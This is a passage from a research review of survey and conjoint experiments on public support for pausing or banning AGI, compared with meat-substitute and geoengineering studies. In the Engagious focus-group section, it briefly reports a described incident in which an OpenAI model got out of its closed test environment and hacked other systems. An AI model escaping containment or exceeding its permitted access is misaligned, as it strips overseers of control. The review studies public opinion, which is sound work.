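The wording also favoured standards. The description of standards mentioned that they would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the description of the ban named no danger it would avert. In the data-centre question, the safeguards included retraining for workers, which may have attracted voters who care little about AI safety. The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims majority support for data centres with safeguards. A majority did prefer them to data centres without rules, but only 47 per cent preferred them to a ban.

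The sample came from opt-in web panels, but the data-centre result is close to that of a nationally representative survey conducted that summer. In that survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre near their home.

Every voter seems to have answered every version of these questions. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full questionnaire, marks questions that went to only part of the sample, such as the one about people's 2024 vote, but it does not mark the questions on bans. The institute did split its sample for some tests of wording, but it reports those for other questions. If everyone did answer both versions, at least 42 per cent of voters chose the ban over no regulation and then did not choose it over standards. No more than 13 per cent were unsure the second time, so at least 29 per cent must have moved from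 the ban to standards. People who see similar questions in a row can also notice what is changing and adjust their answers to seem reasonable. Giving each version to a different random group would have avoided this.

Voters rejected the ban, but 82 per cent in the same survey agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is close to what the ban would require, although the ban would also cover systems that are more powerful than today's but not smarter than people. Many voters apparently want companies to prove control before going ahead, but dislike calling that requirement a ban.

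None of this tests a substitute for AGI, since mandatory standards are an alternative policy to the ban. To test a substitute, the institute would have had to pair the ban with an offer of tools, such as public funding for AI tools that find new medicines. If 30 per cent of one random group had chosen this package over standards, and 21 per cent of another had chosen the ban alone over standards, the nine-point difference would be the effect of the offer.

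Even so, a ban's main competitor for public support in the survey is a milder policy of standards, which seems to provide both safety and cures. Advocates of a ban can at best match the cures by offering tools, so they would also have to convince voters that standards are not safe enough.

### How people weigh safety against the gains from AI

A better way to measure how much each feature of a policy matters is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's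 safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

Respondents chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. That average includes the roughly 43 per cent of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, which could not reveal a preference between the aims. In the other pairs, respondents must have favoured safety by about 21 points, or roughly 61 to 39. Some of those who chose innovation will have cared more about who wrote the rules, or will have clicked without much thought.

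The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs also favoured safety less strongly. If hopes for innovation explain these differences, offering a substitute could win over more people in Asia and among the well-off, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this.

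About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though the results were slightly stronger among those who passed. A bigger problem for this question is that no proposal involved a pause, AGI or medicine. "Technological innovation" is abstract, so respondents could give it up without thinking about any particular treatment that might arrive later. Lundgren and Tallberg reduced this problem by describing concrete benefits and risks before each set of choices. They could test the offer by adding one more feature to their design, such as whether the government would also fund AI tools for medical research.

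An older experiment, run in 2019 and reported in Ehret's *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022), tested more directly what people would prohibit. In it, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China saw pairs of algorithms and chose which one of each pair to prohibit. The algorithms varied randomly in seven ways, including how much unemployment they might cause, how many jobs they would create, how they treated private data and how much they discriminated. Ehret predicted that people would be less likely to prohibit an algorithm that created jobs. Economic and ethical features both strongly affected people's choices, and their relative importance varied considerably between countries.

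Ehret's results support one assumption behind the offer, that people consider economic gains when deciding what to forbid. If someone chooses not to prohibit an algorithm because it creates jobs, getting the same jobs from another source should make them less reluctant to prohibit it. Ehret did not test this, since the jobs always came from the algorithm that respondents could prohibit. The samples were small, at fewer than 200 people per country on average, and respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair even if they wanted to allow both. The data are from before most people had used a chatbot.

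Arguments about the costs of regulation seem to be especially persuasive. Kuo and Gallego's *Public Support for technology regulation* (2023) surveyed 3,500 people in each of five European Union countries about six policies, such as giving trade unions more say over new technology at work. Some respondents read only the policy. Others also read a statement that it could protect certain workers or small businesses, a statement that it could harm growth, prices or service quality, or both statements. The protection statement raised support slightly, but the cost statement lowered it by more, so people who read both were less supportive than people who read neither. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a later survey of six countries including China, India and the United States, found that arguments about risks, costs and non-government ways of regulating AI could all affect support.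 Arguments about costs reduced support the most in the majority of policy areas.

If hearing about benefits that regulation could forfeit turns people against it, then offering another way to get those benefits may win some of them back. This is probably the best experimental reason to think that a substitute could help, but neither study tested such an offer. Campaigners who bring up tool AI unprompted would first have to tell people about a loss that many had never thought about, so the offer may work better as a reply to opponents who have already mentioned cures.

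### Hopeful and frightening messages

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published design to the missing experiment. In late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and made both promises.

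Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent were willing to sign. The table gives each statement's effect in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
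| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear effect |

The balanced statement comes closest to combining a warning about AI with a promise of benefits. It raised demand for intervention by less than the pessimistic statement did, and it made people less willing to sign anything. If an offer of tools had the same effect, campaigners who added it to their warnings would lose some support for government action and some people willing to act. But the benefits the politician promised came from the same technology as the harms, so readers had a reason to want more of it. An offer of tools would separate the benefits from the danger, and people may respond to that differently.

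The results have other limits as evidence about support for restraint. A person who wants politicians to intervene may want them to subsidise AI, and the statements were about jobs, not disease or loss of control. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. Although almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, only about 3 per cent did.

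*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi gave people accounts of existential risk from AI. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This is mildly encouraging for combining messages, but both subjects were dangers, and good news about abundance may well affect fear differently from more bad news.

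Optimistic messages about AI also have to be believable. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants did not believe many of the large claims in an optimistic script about health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or make a patient tutor for children.

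These reactions suggest that people would also disbelieve an equally grand promise about tools. Engagious had more success with a concrete case. Its first script backed its warnings of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. The second script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its closed test environment and hacked others, and participants found the danger much more plausible. A real medicine that researchers found with a narrow tool might likewise make the promised benefits more plausible.

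But Engagious gives no figures, and a few focus groups cannot represent the public. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference between them. The optimistic claims came from a script for the other side of the argument, and people might judge them more favorably from someone who also took the dangers seriously.

Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed a much larger sample of almost 6,200 Americans for *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Respondents read unattributed quotations from well-known people.

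| Source and theme of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV: AI builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley: AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI: AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser: cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, AI investor: developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

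Altman's quotation was the most popular of the three favourable to AI, and 18 per cent disagreed with it, compared with 31 per cent for Andreessen's. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans prefer AI that serves science to AI pursued for its own sake. This does not show whether they prefer tools to AGI, because Altman did not distinguish the two. The quotations also differed in length, tone and subject, and it is easy to agree that people should act morally. Most importantly, agreement with a quotation does not show that reading it changed anyone's mind about a policy.

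Toscano and Stone also ran a true experiment that randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Voters said they would be more likely to support candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. None of the positions concerned AGI or its benefits, but researchers could easily use the same design to test support for a candidate who promised to fund medical AI and halt AGI.

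Advocates of restraint also need to choose which dangers to mention alongside the tools. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last. A campaign that warns of extinction and offers cures would therefore start from the least compelling danger and not address the top two.

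This method can only rank messages against each other. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so their ranking doesn't show whether any of the messages persuades people. Their respondents were also judging what would move them to act, which people often predict badly. Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. All 18 messages were about risks, so the ranking doesn't show whether messages about benefits would help.

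### An experiment that would test the offer

Researchers could test the offer directly with four random groups, much as Kuo and Gallego tested protection and cost.

| Group | What its members read |
|---|---|
| Control | A text on an unrelated subject |
| Risks | The dangers of AGI |
| Risks and tools | The same dangers, and benefits that AI tools can provide without AGI |
| Tools | The benefits of AI tools only |

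The most important comparison is between people who read about both risks and tools and people who read only about risks. Campaigners already warn about the risks, so they need to know whether offering tools as well increases support. Comparing the tools group with the control group would help detect crowding out, especially if the researchers also asked participants how dangerous AGI seems.

All four texts should be about the same length, so that the combined message differs from the others only in content. The passage on tools should describe existing results, because of how Engagious's participants reacted to large promises. It also has to state plainly that the tools would come instead of AGI.

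The main outcome would be support for a pause on AGI. Every group would be asked about it in exactly the same words, because wording alone can change the result by as much as the offer might. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent support for a pause on AI research, while YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent with other wordings. The researchers could add the scales in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which measure support for slowing AI down separately from support for banning AI smarter than humans. They should also ask people to choose between a ban and mandatory standards, because support for the ban could rise much further on that question.

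Stating support takes little effort, so a second outcome should require respondents to give up money or take action. The researchers could give each person a small bonus and let them keep it or donate some of it to an organization that campaigns for a pause. They could also link to a real petition, as Battiston and colleagues did, and count the signatures from each experimental group.

Finally, respondents would read a counter-argument and state their support again. A random half of each group could read that a general model is close to curing a common cancer, and the other half that China will build AGI first. If the offer works by replacing lost benefits, the cancer argument should reduce support less among people who have read about tools than among those who haven't, while the China argument should reduce it equally in both groups. If reading about tools protected support equally against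 both arguments, that would suggest the text had only made people feel better about restraint in general.

The size of the sample depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 per cent of Americans supported an immediate pause. Suppose that the offer would raise this to 68 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the number of people needed in each group is

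*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. Putting in 0.64 and 0.68 gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2176) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,200.

Four groups would therefore need about 8,800 people. A typical poll of 1,000 would have 250 in each group and could reliably detect only a rise of about 11 points or more. The required sample size would differ for other questions.

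| What the researchers want to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Support for a pause rises from 64% to 68% | 2,200 |
| Support for a pause rises from 64% to 66% | 8,900 |
| Choice of a ban over standards rises from 21% to 25% | 1,700 |
| Petition signatures rise from 3% to 4% | 5,300 |
| The offer adds 4 points more when people have also read about risks | 4,400 |

These samples would need to be larger if some respondents were inattentive. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, 39 per cent failed an attention check. If the same share ignored the text completely, a 4-point effect among the rest would shrink to 2.4 points overall, and each group would need about 5,900 people. Battiston and colleagues addressed inattention by requiring respondents to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

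A follow-up survey some weeks later would be worth the expense, since the effects that Battiston and colleagues found did not last. They resurveyed only about a quarter of their respondents. At that rate, a study would have to start with 8,400 people in each group to have 2,200 left, so paying people well to return would probably be cheaper.

The sample would also contain few enthusiasts. If they make up 17 per cent of the public, as in the Future of Life Institute's survey, each group of 2,200 would include only about 370 of them. The experiment could miss an effect of less than ten points among the people the offer is supposed to persuade. The researchers should therefore recruit extra enthusiasts, and could also give the texts to people who build AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) set a precedent by testing how safeguards affect support for a hypothetical AI project among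 both AI researchers and the public.

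## Does hearing about meat substitutes make people readier to restrict animal farming?

Meat substitutes are the closest experimental parallel to offering AI tools in place of AGI. Most people enjoy meat, campaigners have a moral case for restricting how farmers produce it, and new technology promises the same food without the suffering. Companies already sell close plant-based imitations and are developing cultured meat, grown from animal cells without slaughter. Hardly anyone could buy cultured meat when researchers ran the main experiments, so participants had to take its qualities on trust, as voters would with most of the cures that AI tools might find.

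If people are more willing to support a restriction when they expect to lose less from it, hearing about meat substitutes should make them more willing to restrict animal farming. The parallel with AGI is limited, because meat is a daily habit while the cures expected from AGI don't exist yet. Farming also mainly harms animals, whereas AGI might harm the voters themselves.

### Reading about meat that few people have tried

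*The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) describes an experiment for the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social change. The 1,502 participants were Americans who do small paid tasks online, with the same mix of ages and genders as the country. Each read an article of about 230 words on one of four topics: cultured meat; plant-based meat that would soon look, taste and feel exactly like the real thing; simple plant foods, such as pulses and mushrooms, that don't imitate meat closely; or the use of mobile phone data to prevent traffic jams. The three food articles contained the same criticism of livestock farming, citing close confinement, the environment and human health.

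Participants then answered five questions, which Harris averaged into a scale of opposition to animal farming. Three measured support for banning factory farming, slaughterhouses and all animal farming. The other two measured discomfort with how the food industry uses animals and willingness to join a demonstration.

People who read about cultured or realistic plant-based meat scored 0.17 points lower than everyone else, equivalent to one in six of them answering every question one point lower. The two products had similar effects. Opposition was almost the same among people who read about simple plant foods and those who read about traffic. Harris describes a 5-point scale, but the survey's code scores answers from 1 to 7.

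This is crowding out, but the effect is small, at 0.08 standard deviations. A drop of that size would lower American support for an immediate pause on advanced AI from 64 per cent to about 61. A study would need roughly 4,100 people in each group to detect an effect this small reliably.

The comparison with simple plant foods is statistically stronger, and it is more informative for campaigners because both groups read the same criticism of farming. The drop relative to the traffic article was nearly as large, at 0.15 points, but it would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and Harris used a more lenient one. It is therefore fairly clear that realistic substitutes did worse than simple plant foods, but less clear that they did worse than saying nothing.

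Harris suggests that readers may have thought technology would solve the problems of farming anyway. The articles encouraged this conclusion, since they ended with the hope that the new products would become as popular as meat, perhaps more so, and never mentioned that a law might be needed. An advocate of limits on AGI would normally argue for the limits and offer the tools in the same message, which might have a different effect.

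### Moral judgements about meat

Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024), in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, report a larger experiment with 6,000 Americans. Everyone first read about the harms that critics attribute to meat production. One group then read about a new cultured meatball, a second about a plant-based one and a third about a conventional one. Almost everyone watched a 90-second undercover video from a large pig farm. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a warning alone with a warning plus an offer of tools, which would be the most useful comparison for AI.

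The researchers expected good substitutes to increase moral concern. They reasoned from a model of motivated beliefs, in which people choose what to tell themselves about farming before they choose what to eat. Suppose that someone eats *m* meals of meat a week, feels guilt of strength *g* and thinks each meal does harm *x*. Their discomfort is *g* × *x* × *m*. They want their beliefs to be accurate, but they also want to feel comfortable, and *w* is the weight they give to comfort. Believing in one more unit of harm costs them

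*w* × *g* × *m*.

With *w* at 0.5, *g* at 1 and ten meals a week, the cost is 5. If a substitute cuts the meals to four, the cost falls to 2, and the person has less reason to avoid the truth about farming. Someone who would never eat the substitute still eats ten meals, so their beliefs should stay the same. Under the model, news of a substitute should therefore either increase concern or have no effect.

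Reading about cultured meat rather than conventional meat lowered people's agreement that vegetarian food is morally preferable to factory-farmed meat by 0.24 points on a 5-point scale. Those who read about cultured meat also offered 55 cents less of a possible $20 bonus to an animal charity, but this difference was not statistically significant. Reading about a plant-based meatball lowered agreement with the moral statement by 0.08 points, which was not significant either. Only about 600 people were in that group, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as that of cultured meat.

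The fall in moral agreement is unlikely to be a fluke. Freitas-Groff and colleagues obtained similar results in two other experiments with 5,175 people in total. They questioned the main sample again a month later, and 81 per cent responded. The effects on moral beliefs had largely lasted, unlike the effects Battiston and colleagues found for statements about AI.

### Whether liking the product makes a difference

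Most participants did not find cultured meat appealing, although a majority said they would eat it. Nearly 40 per cent were not at all interested in it, and almost 20 per cent more leaned towards not being interested. People who liked it more also expressed more moral concern about farming, but they may already have cared more about animals.

To test whether liking cultured meat caused the concern about animals, the researchers had shown a random half of the cultured-meat group hostile comments calling it "disgusting" and "unnatural". People who did not see the comments liked cultured meat 0.23 points more, on an index from 2 to 10. Because the split was random, the two halves should have been equally concerned about animals beforehand. If the comments affected other beliefs only by making cultured meat less appealing, any later difference in those beliefs must come from the difference in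 liking. Economists call this the instrumental-variable method.

For example, the comments lowered belief that meat production harms animals by 0.062 points. Dividing this by 0.227, the more exact figure for the difference in liking, suggests that each extra point of liking adds about 0.27 points of belief in harm. The researchers' full calculation, which also adjusts for earlier answers, gives 0.30.

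| Outcome | Effect of reading about cultured meat | Effect of liking it one point more |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian food is morally preferable | −0.24 | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Donation to an animal charity | −$0.55 (not significant) | +$0.23 (not significant) |
| Meat production harms animals | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.30 |
| That harm is important | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |
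| Expects to eat less meat | −0.19 (not significant) | +1.06 |
| Value of conventional meat relative to plant-based meat | +12% (significant only at the 10% level) | −42% |

Liking cultured meat seems to make people believe more strongly that animals are harmed, expect to eat less meat and value conventional meat less. The evidence that it changes their moral preference or their donations is much weaker. For someone who rated cultured meat four out of five, news of it would raise moral preference by an estimated 0.18 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9. That estimate is far too uncertain to show that a well-liked substitute would reverse the fall.

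The method's main assumption, that the comments affect views on farming only by changing how much people like cultured meat, may also be wrong. Someone who reads that cultured meat is unnatural may start to think of ordinary meat as natural and therefore acceptable, whatever they think of cultured meat. The comments would then change beliefs about farming directly, and the second column of effects would overstate how much liking cultured meat matters.

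Only the hostile comments changed how much people liked cultured meat. Three articles defending it had no effect, including one that argued that being natural does not make a thing good. If AI tools are similar, opponents of restraint may discredit them more easily than advocates can promote them.

None of these outcomes measures support for a law. People can think vegetarian food is morally better and still oppose a ban on factory farming, perhaps because they think diet is a private matter. Harris's scale is closer to the question about AI because most of its questions concern bans. The average score on the scale fell, but Harris found no significant change on the question about discomfort with how the industry uses animals. The articles may therefore have weakened support for action more than they weakened sympathy for animals, though a single question is a less precise measure than an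 average of five.

### People who have eaten the substitutes

Eating a meat substitute and liking it is different from reading about one. Fesenfeld, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *How information, social norms, and experience with novel meat substitutes*, surveyed 1,360 people in the United States and 1,230 in China. They asked how often people had eaten plant-based meat in the past year and whether they supported policies such as meat taxes and meat-free days in public cafeterias. Among Americans, eating substitutes was the second-strongest predictor of support for policies to reduce meat consumption, after general beliefs about government intervention.

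This fits the idea that substitutes build support, but the researchers did not decide who ate them. People who eat substitutes may already worry about the climate or live with a vegetarian. Fesenfeld and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, including diet, shopping priorities and how often friends and family ate substitutes, but they could not adjust for everything that leads people to try them.

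Their Chinese results give some reason to suspect that this happened. About 81 per cent of the Chinese respondents had eaten substitutes in the past year, against 51 per cent of the Americans, and soy protein has a long history in Chinese cooking. If eating substitutes caused support for restrictions, it should have been a strong predictor in China too, but the best predictor there was how much people cared about sustainability when they shopped. Where substitutes are ordinary food, eating them is a weaker sign of a person's politics. But the countries differ in many other ways, and the Chinese sample was younger, richer and more urban than the country's population.

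The same study included a randomised experiment, which had more positive results than the two American ones. Some participants read only a definition of plant-based meat. Others also read about the harms of meat and the advantages of substitutes for health, animals and the environment. In both countries this message raised support for policies to reduce meat consumption, and effects across the study's outcomes ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 points on 7-point scales. Adding examples of celebrities and fellow citizens who were eating less meat did not increase the effects.

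This experiment shows that a message can promote substitutes and still increase support for restrictions. But everyone in it heard that substitutes existed, so it cannot show whether mentioning them helps. Support may have risen only because of what people heard about the harms of meat. The substitutes were also already in shops, and most of the policies were milder than the bans in Harris's survey. Someone who thinks new products make a slaughterhouse ban unnecessary might still accept a meat-free day in the cafeteria.

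Fesenfeld and colleagues also found signs that the message worked better on Americans who ate substitutes more often, but this result disappeared when they adjusted for other differences. The effect of experience with substitutes on policy support therefore remains uncertain, and they recommend experiments that randomly vary how much experience people get, for instance in cafeterias.

A French experiment came closer to offering people the product itself. In *Eliciting Non-hypothetical Willingness-to-pay for Novel Products*, Espinosa and Treich (2023) asked 158 students how much of their participation money they would spend on a cultured substitute for foie gras. The students saw the producer's advertising and knew that the product might never arrive. On average they offered about €3 for 100 grams, and fewer than one in five would not buy it at any price. Afterwards they gave fewer justifications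 for eating meat, as the motivated-belief model predicts.

The French students may have reacted differently from the Americans because they liked the product more or because they had less to give up. Only about 40 per cent of French households bought foie gras in 2020, and those that did ate about half a kilogram over the year. Giving up meatballs would affect many more meals. The study was also small, and people who make fewer excuses for meat may still oppose a ban.

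Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured whether people would eat or buy the substitutes. None of it appears to have repeated the American experiments with support for a ban as the outcome. *Improving perceptions of cultivated meat and plant-based proteins in Singapore*, a 2025 paper by Chloe Tan and colleagues, tested education and tasting. The samples were ordinary chicken nuggets with new labels, so the supposed substitute tasted exactly like meat (Faunalytics, *Education And Taste-Testing Show Promise For Promoting Cultivated Meat*). According to Future of Protein Production, attitudes will probably shift before social norms and settled preferences do, so even a perfect imitation may take a long time to change what people regard as normal.

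### Which explanations would carry over to AI

News of cultured meat seemed to make people value conventional meat more, even relative to plant-based meat. Freitas-Groff and colleagues favour the explanation that people were reacting against a threat to ordinary meat. Participants already knew about vegetarian products, which had not displaced meat, but cultured meat might. This explanation also fits Harris's finding that simple plant foods had no effect while realistic plant-based meat did. But participants in these two studies were not asked whether they felt threatened. Freitas-Groff and colleagues also mention that people may have expected cultured meat to replace the alternatives they preferred. They would then expect to eat more ordinary meat and would have more reason to excuse it.

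This reaction should carry over only weakly to cures, because people are not yet in the habit of using them. It is a greater risk with the general assistants that people use every day, so advocates who would let people keep these assistants could begin by saying so.

The belief that technology will solve the problem anyway explains Harris's result better than it explains the fall in moral agreement. If cultured meat is about to replace farming, a ban seems less necessary, but vegetarian food is still just as morally preferable in the meantime. The two experiments may have detected different reactions, in which case it would be unwise to look for a single remedy.

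Of the explanations, this belief is the most likely to carry over to AI, where it would be more mistaken. Every shopper who switches to a good meat substitute buys less meat, so farming could shrink without a ban. AI tools would not stop AGI in the same way, but a voter who hears that safe AI is curing diseases may not realize this. No meat study has tested whether telling people that a law is still needed removes the crowding out, and it would be easy to add a sentence saying so to Harris's design.

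Dislike of the substitute probably matters a lot for meat. *Not on my plate! Challenges to promote meat substitutes* (2026), a survey of 1,088 French people, found that they would pay less for cultured meat than for plant-based alternatives. Some people also have moral doubts about it. Participants in *Public attitudes toward the use of technology* gave laboratory meat an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1, very wrong, to 7, very right. An unappealing substitute may even make people see ordinary meat more favourably. Harris cites a 2018 experiment by Michael Siegrist and colleagues in which people who had read about laboratory meat rated ordinary meat as more natural, and were more willing to eat it, than people who had read about organic meat. Part of that difference may be because reading about organic meat made ordinary meat seem worse.

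Disgust of this kind should matter less for cures, because a patient takes the same pill whether a narrow program or an AGI designed it. The closest equivalent is doubt about whether narrow tools can find the pill. Dislike could carry over fully to assistants, tutors and other products that people use directly, because users would notice if the permitted version were worse than the one they had heard about.

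The motivated-belief model also suggests a benefit that the simple model of support leaves out. Someone who hopes AGI will save a sick relative may prefer not to think about its dangers, but might find it easier to take them seriously if they came to trust that tools could help instead. The effect may be weaker than for meat, since a person who hopes for a cure has done nothing to feel guilty about. The meat experiments also suggest that hearing about the substitute may not be enough, and that the person would have to want it.

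Giving people first-hand experience may be harder with AI than with food. Anyone can try a plant-based burger, but few people see a program that predicts protein structures, and a patient may never learn that one helped design a medicine. The AI people know first-hand is mostly the general assistant on their phone. If familiarity builds trust, much of that trust may go to the companies that want to build AGI, unless advocates of restraint can persuade people that they would keep assistants like these.

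## Does hearing about a technical fix weaken support for climate policy?

Geoengineering means deliberately intervening in the Earth's climate to limit global warming or its effects. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) divides it into two kinds. Carbon dioxide removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air or the ocean, for instance with machines that filter air. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, perhaps with a haze of fine particles high in the atmosphere.

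Many people fear that the public will see less need to cut emissions once it hears of a technical fix. Researchers call this moral hazard, a term from insurance. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so may be less careful about locking up at night. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, people once had the same worry about adapting to climate change, which is now an accepted part of climate strategy.

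Tool AI differs from a climate fix, which is an alternative to cutting emissions and so makes cuts seem less necessary. Tool AI is a substitute for AGI itself, so it would make AGI easier to give up. The climate experiments therefore show what may happen if listeners mistake tool AI for a solution to the danger of AGI.

### Less worry, and perhaps less support

In 2017, Kim Wolske and three colleagues published an experiment with 984 American adults. Some read about carbon removal in general, and others about a single method. EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that reading about technological methods made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for policies to cut emissions. The pattern was strongest among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect, and increased support among conservatives.

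The fall in support was indirect, which is weaker evidence than a fall in overall support. Suppose a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points, and support for climate policy is 0.5 points lower among people who feel one point less threatened. The indirect effect is then a fall of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. If the text also raises support by 0.1 points in some other way, overall support stays the same. Wolske and her colleagues found gains that offset part of the fall in some cases. They randomised only what people read, so the link between feeling threatened and supporting policy may partly reflect other differences between worried and unworried people.

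The same four researchers later ran two more experiments on carbon removal, one of which also varied whether people read about the effects of climate change. This time, carbon removal messages had very small or no effects on perceived threat and policy support, according to Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022). Sol Hart, one of the four, concluded that communicators "shouldn't be overly concerned" about mentioning the technology. This result probably deserves more weight than the first because it comes from the team that originally reported the problem.

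Support fell more clearly when the description was very optimistic. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, gave Americans different accounts of geoengineering. An account suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change reduced support for cutting emissions, but a more moderate account did not. Support fell among both conservatives and other respondents, so the optimistic account did not just give people who already disliked climate policy an excuse to reject it.

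### Larger tests with neutral descriptions

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, took more care than most to avoid misleading results. They told 2,500 Americans that the study was about current topics, and kept the 2,284 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Each participant read a short text on abortion, one on gene editing, and one on either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study, click on a link to a real petition, and give their views on several policies.

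| Outcome | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Hearing about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.21 points in support for the carbon tax. Their best estimate is a fall of 0.08 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations, close to the 0.08 standard deviations that Harris found for realistic meat substitutes. The study is good evidence against a large loss of support, but not against a loss as small as the one in the meat experiment.

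*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,509 Americans, with almost the same four-group design that would best test the effect of offering AI tools. All participants read an explanation of global warming. One group read nothing more, a second also read that cutting emissions is essential, a third read about solar geoengineering and its risks, and a fourth read both messages. The researchers measured support for eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards.

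No message had a significant effect on average support. People who read both messages were 0.05 standard deviations more supportive than those who read neither, and the margin of error allows for at most a very small decrease. Contrary to the moral hazard argument, reading about geoengineering also made people 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions.

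The largest study, Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental group to about 340,000 people in three experiments in 2018 and 2019. In the first, users were about equally likely to "like" the group's page whether an advertisement mentioned solar geoengineering or clean technology. Clear differences appeared only with an aggressive message about "Big Oil", and only when the researchers looked at liberals and conservatives separately.

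The other two experiments compared an advertisement about cutting emissions with several about geoengineering, including one that called solar geoengineering a distraction from cutting emissions and another that presented it as a way to limit climate change without cutting them. The table shows the share of users who responded.

| Advertisement | Newsletter sign-ups, liberals | Newsletter sign-ups, moderates | Likes, liberals | Likes, moderates |
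|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 2.70% | 2.55% |
| Geoengineering is a distraction | 0.89% | 0.86% | 3.07% | 3.56% |
| Geoengineering instead of cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 2.74% | 2.40% |

The newsletter results are less reassuring than the paper's title. Among liberals, mentioning geoengineering cut sign-ups by between 39 and 57 per cent, which Merk and Wagner describe as crowding out. But sign-ups fell most with the advertisement that told people to concentrate on emissions. Its readers are very unlikely to have decided that cuts were unnecessary, and may have lost interest in a longer message about an unfamiliar subject. The third advertisement also asked for help in exploring geoengineering, so ignoring it does not show a lack of support for cutting emissions.

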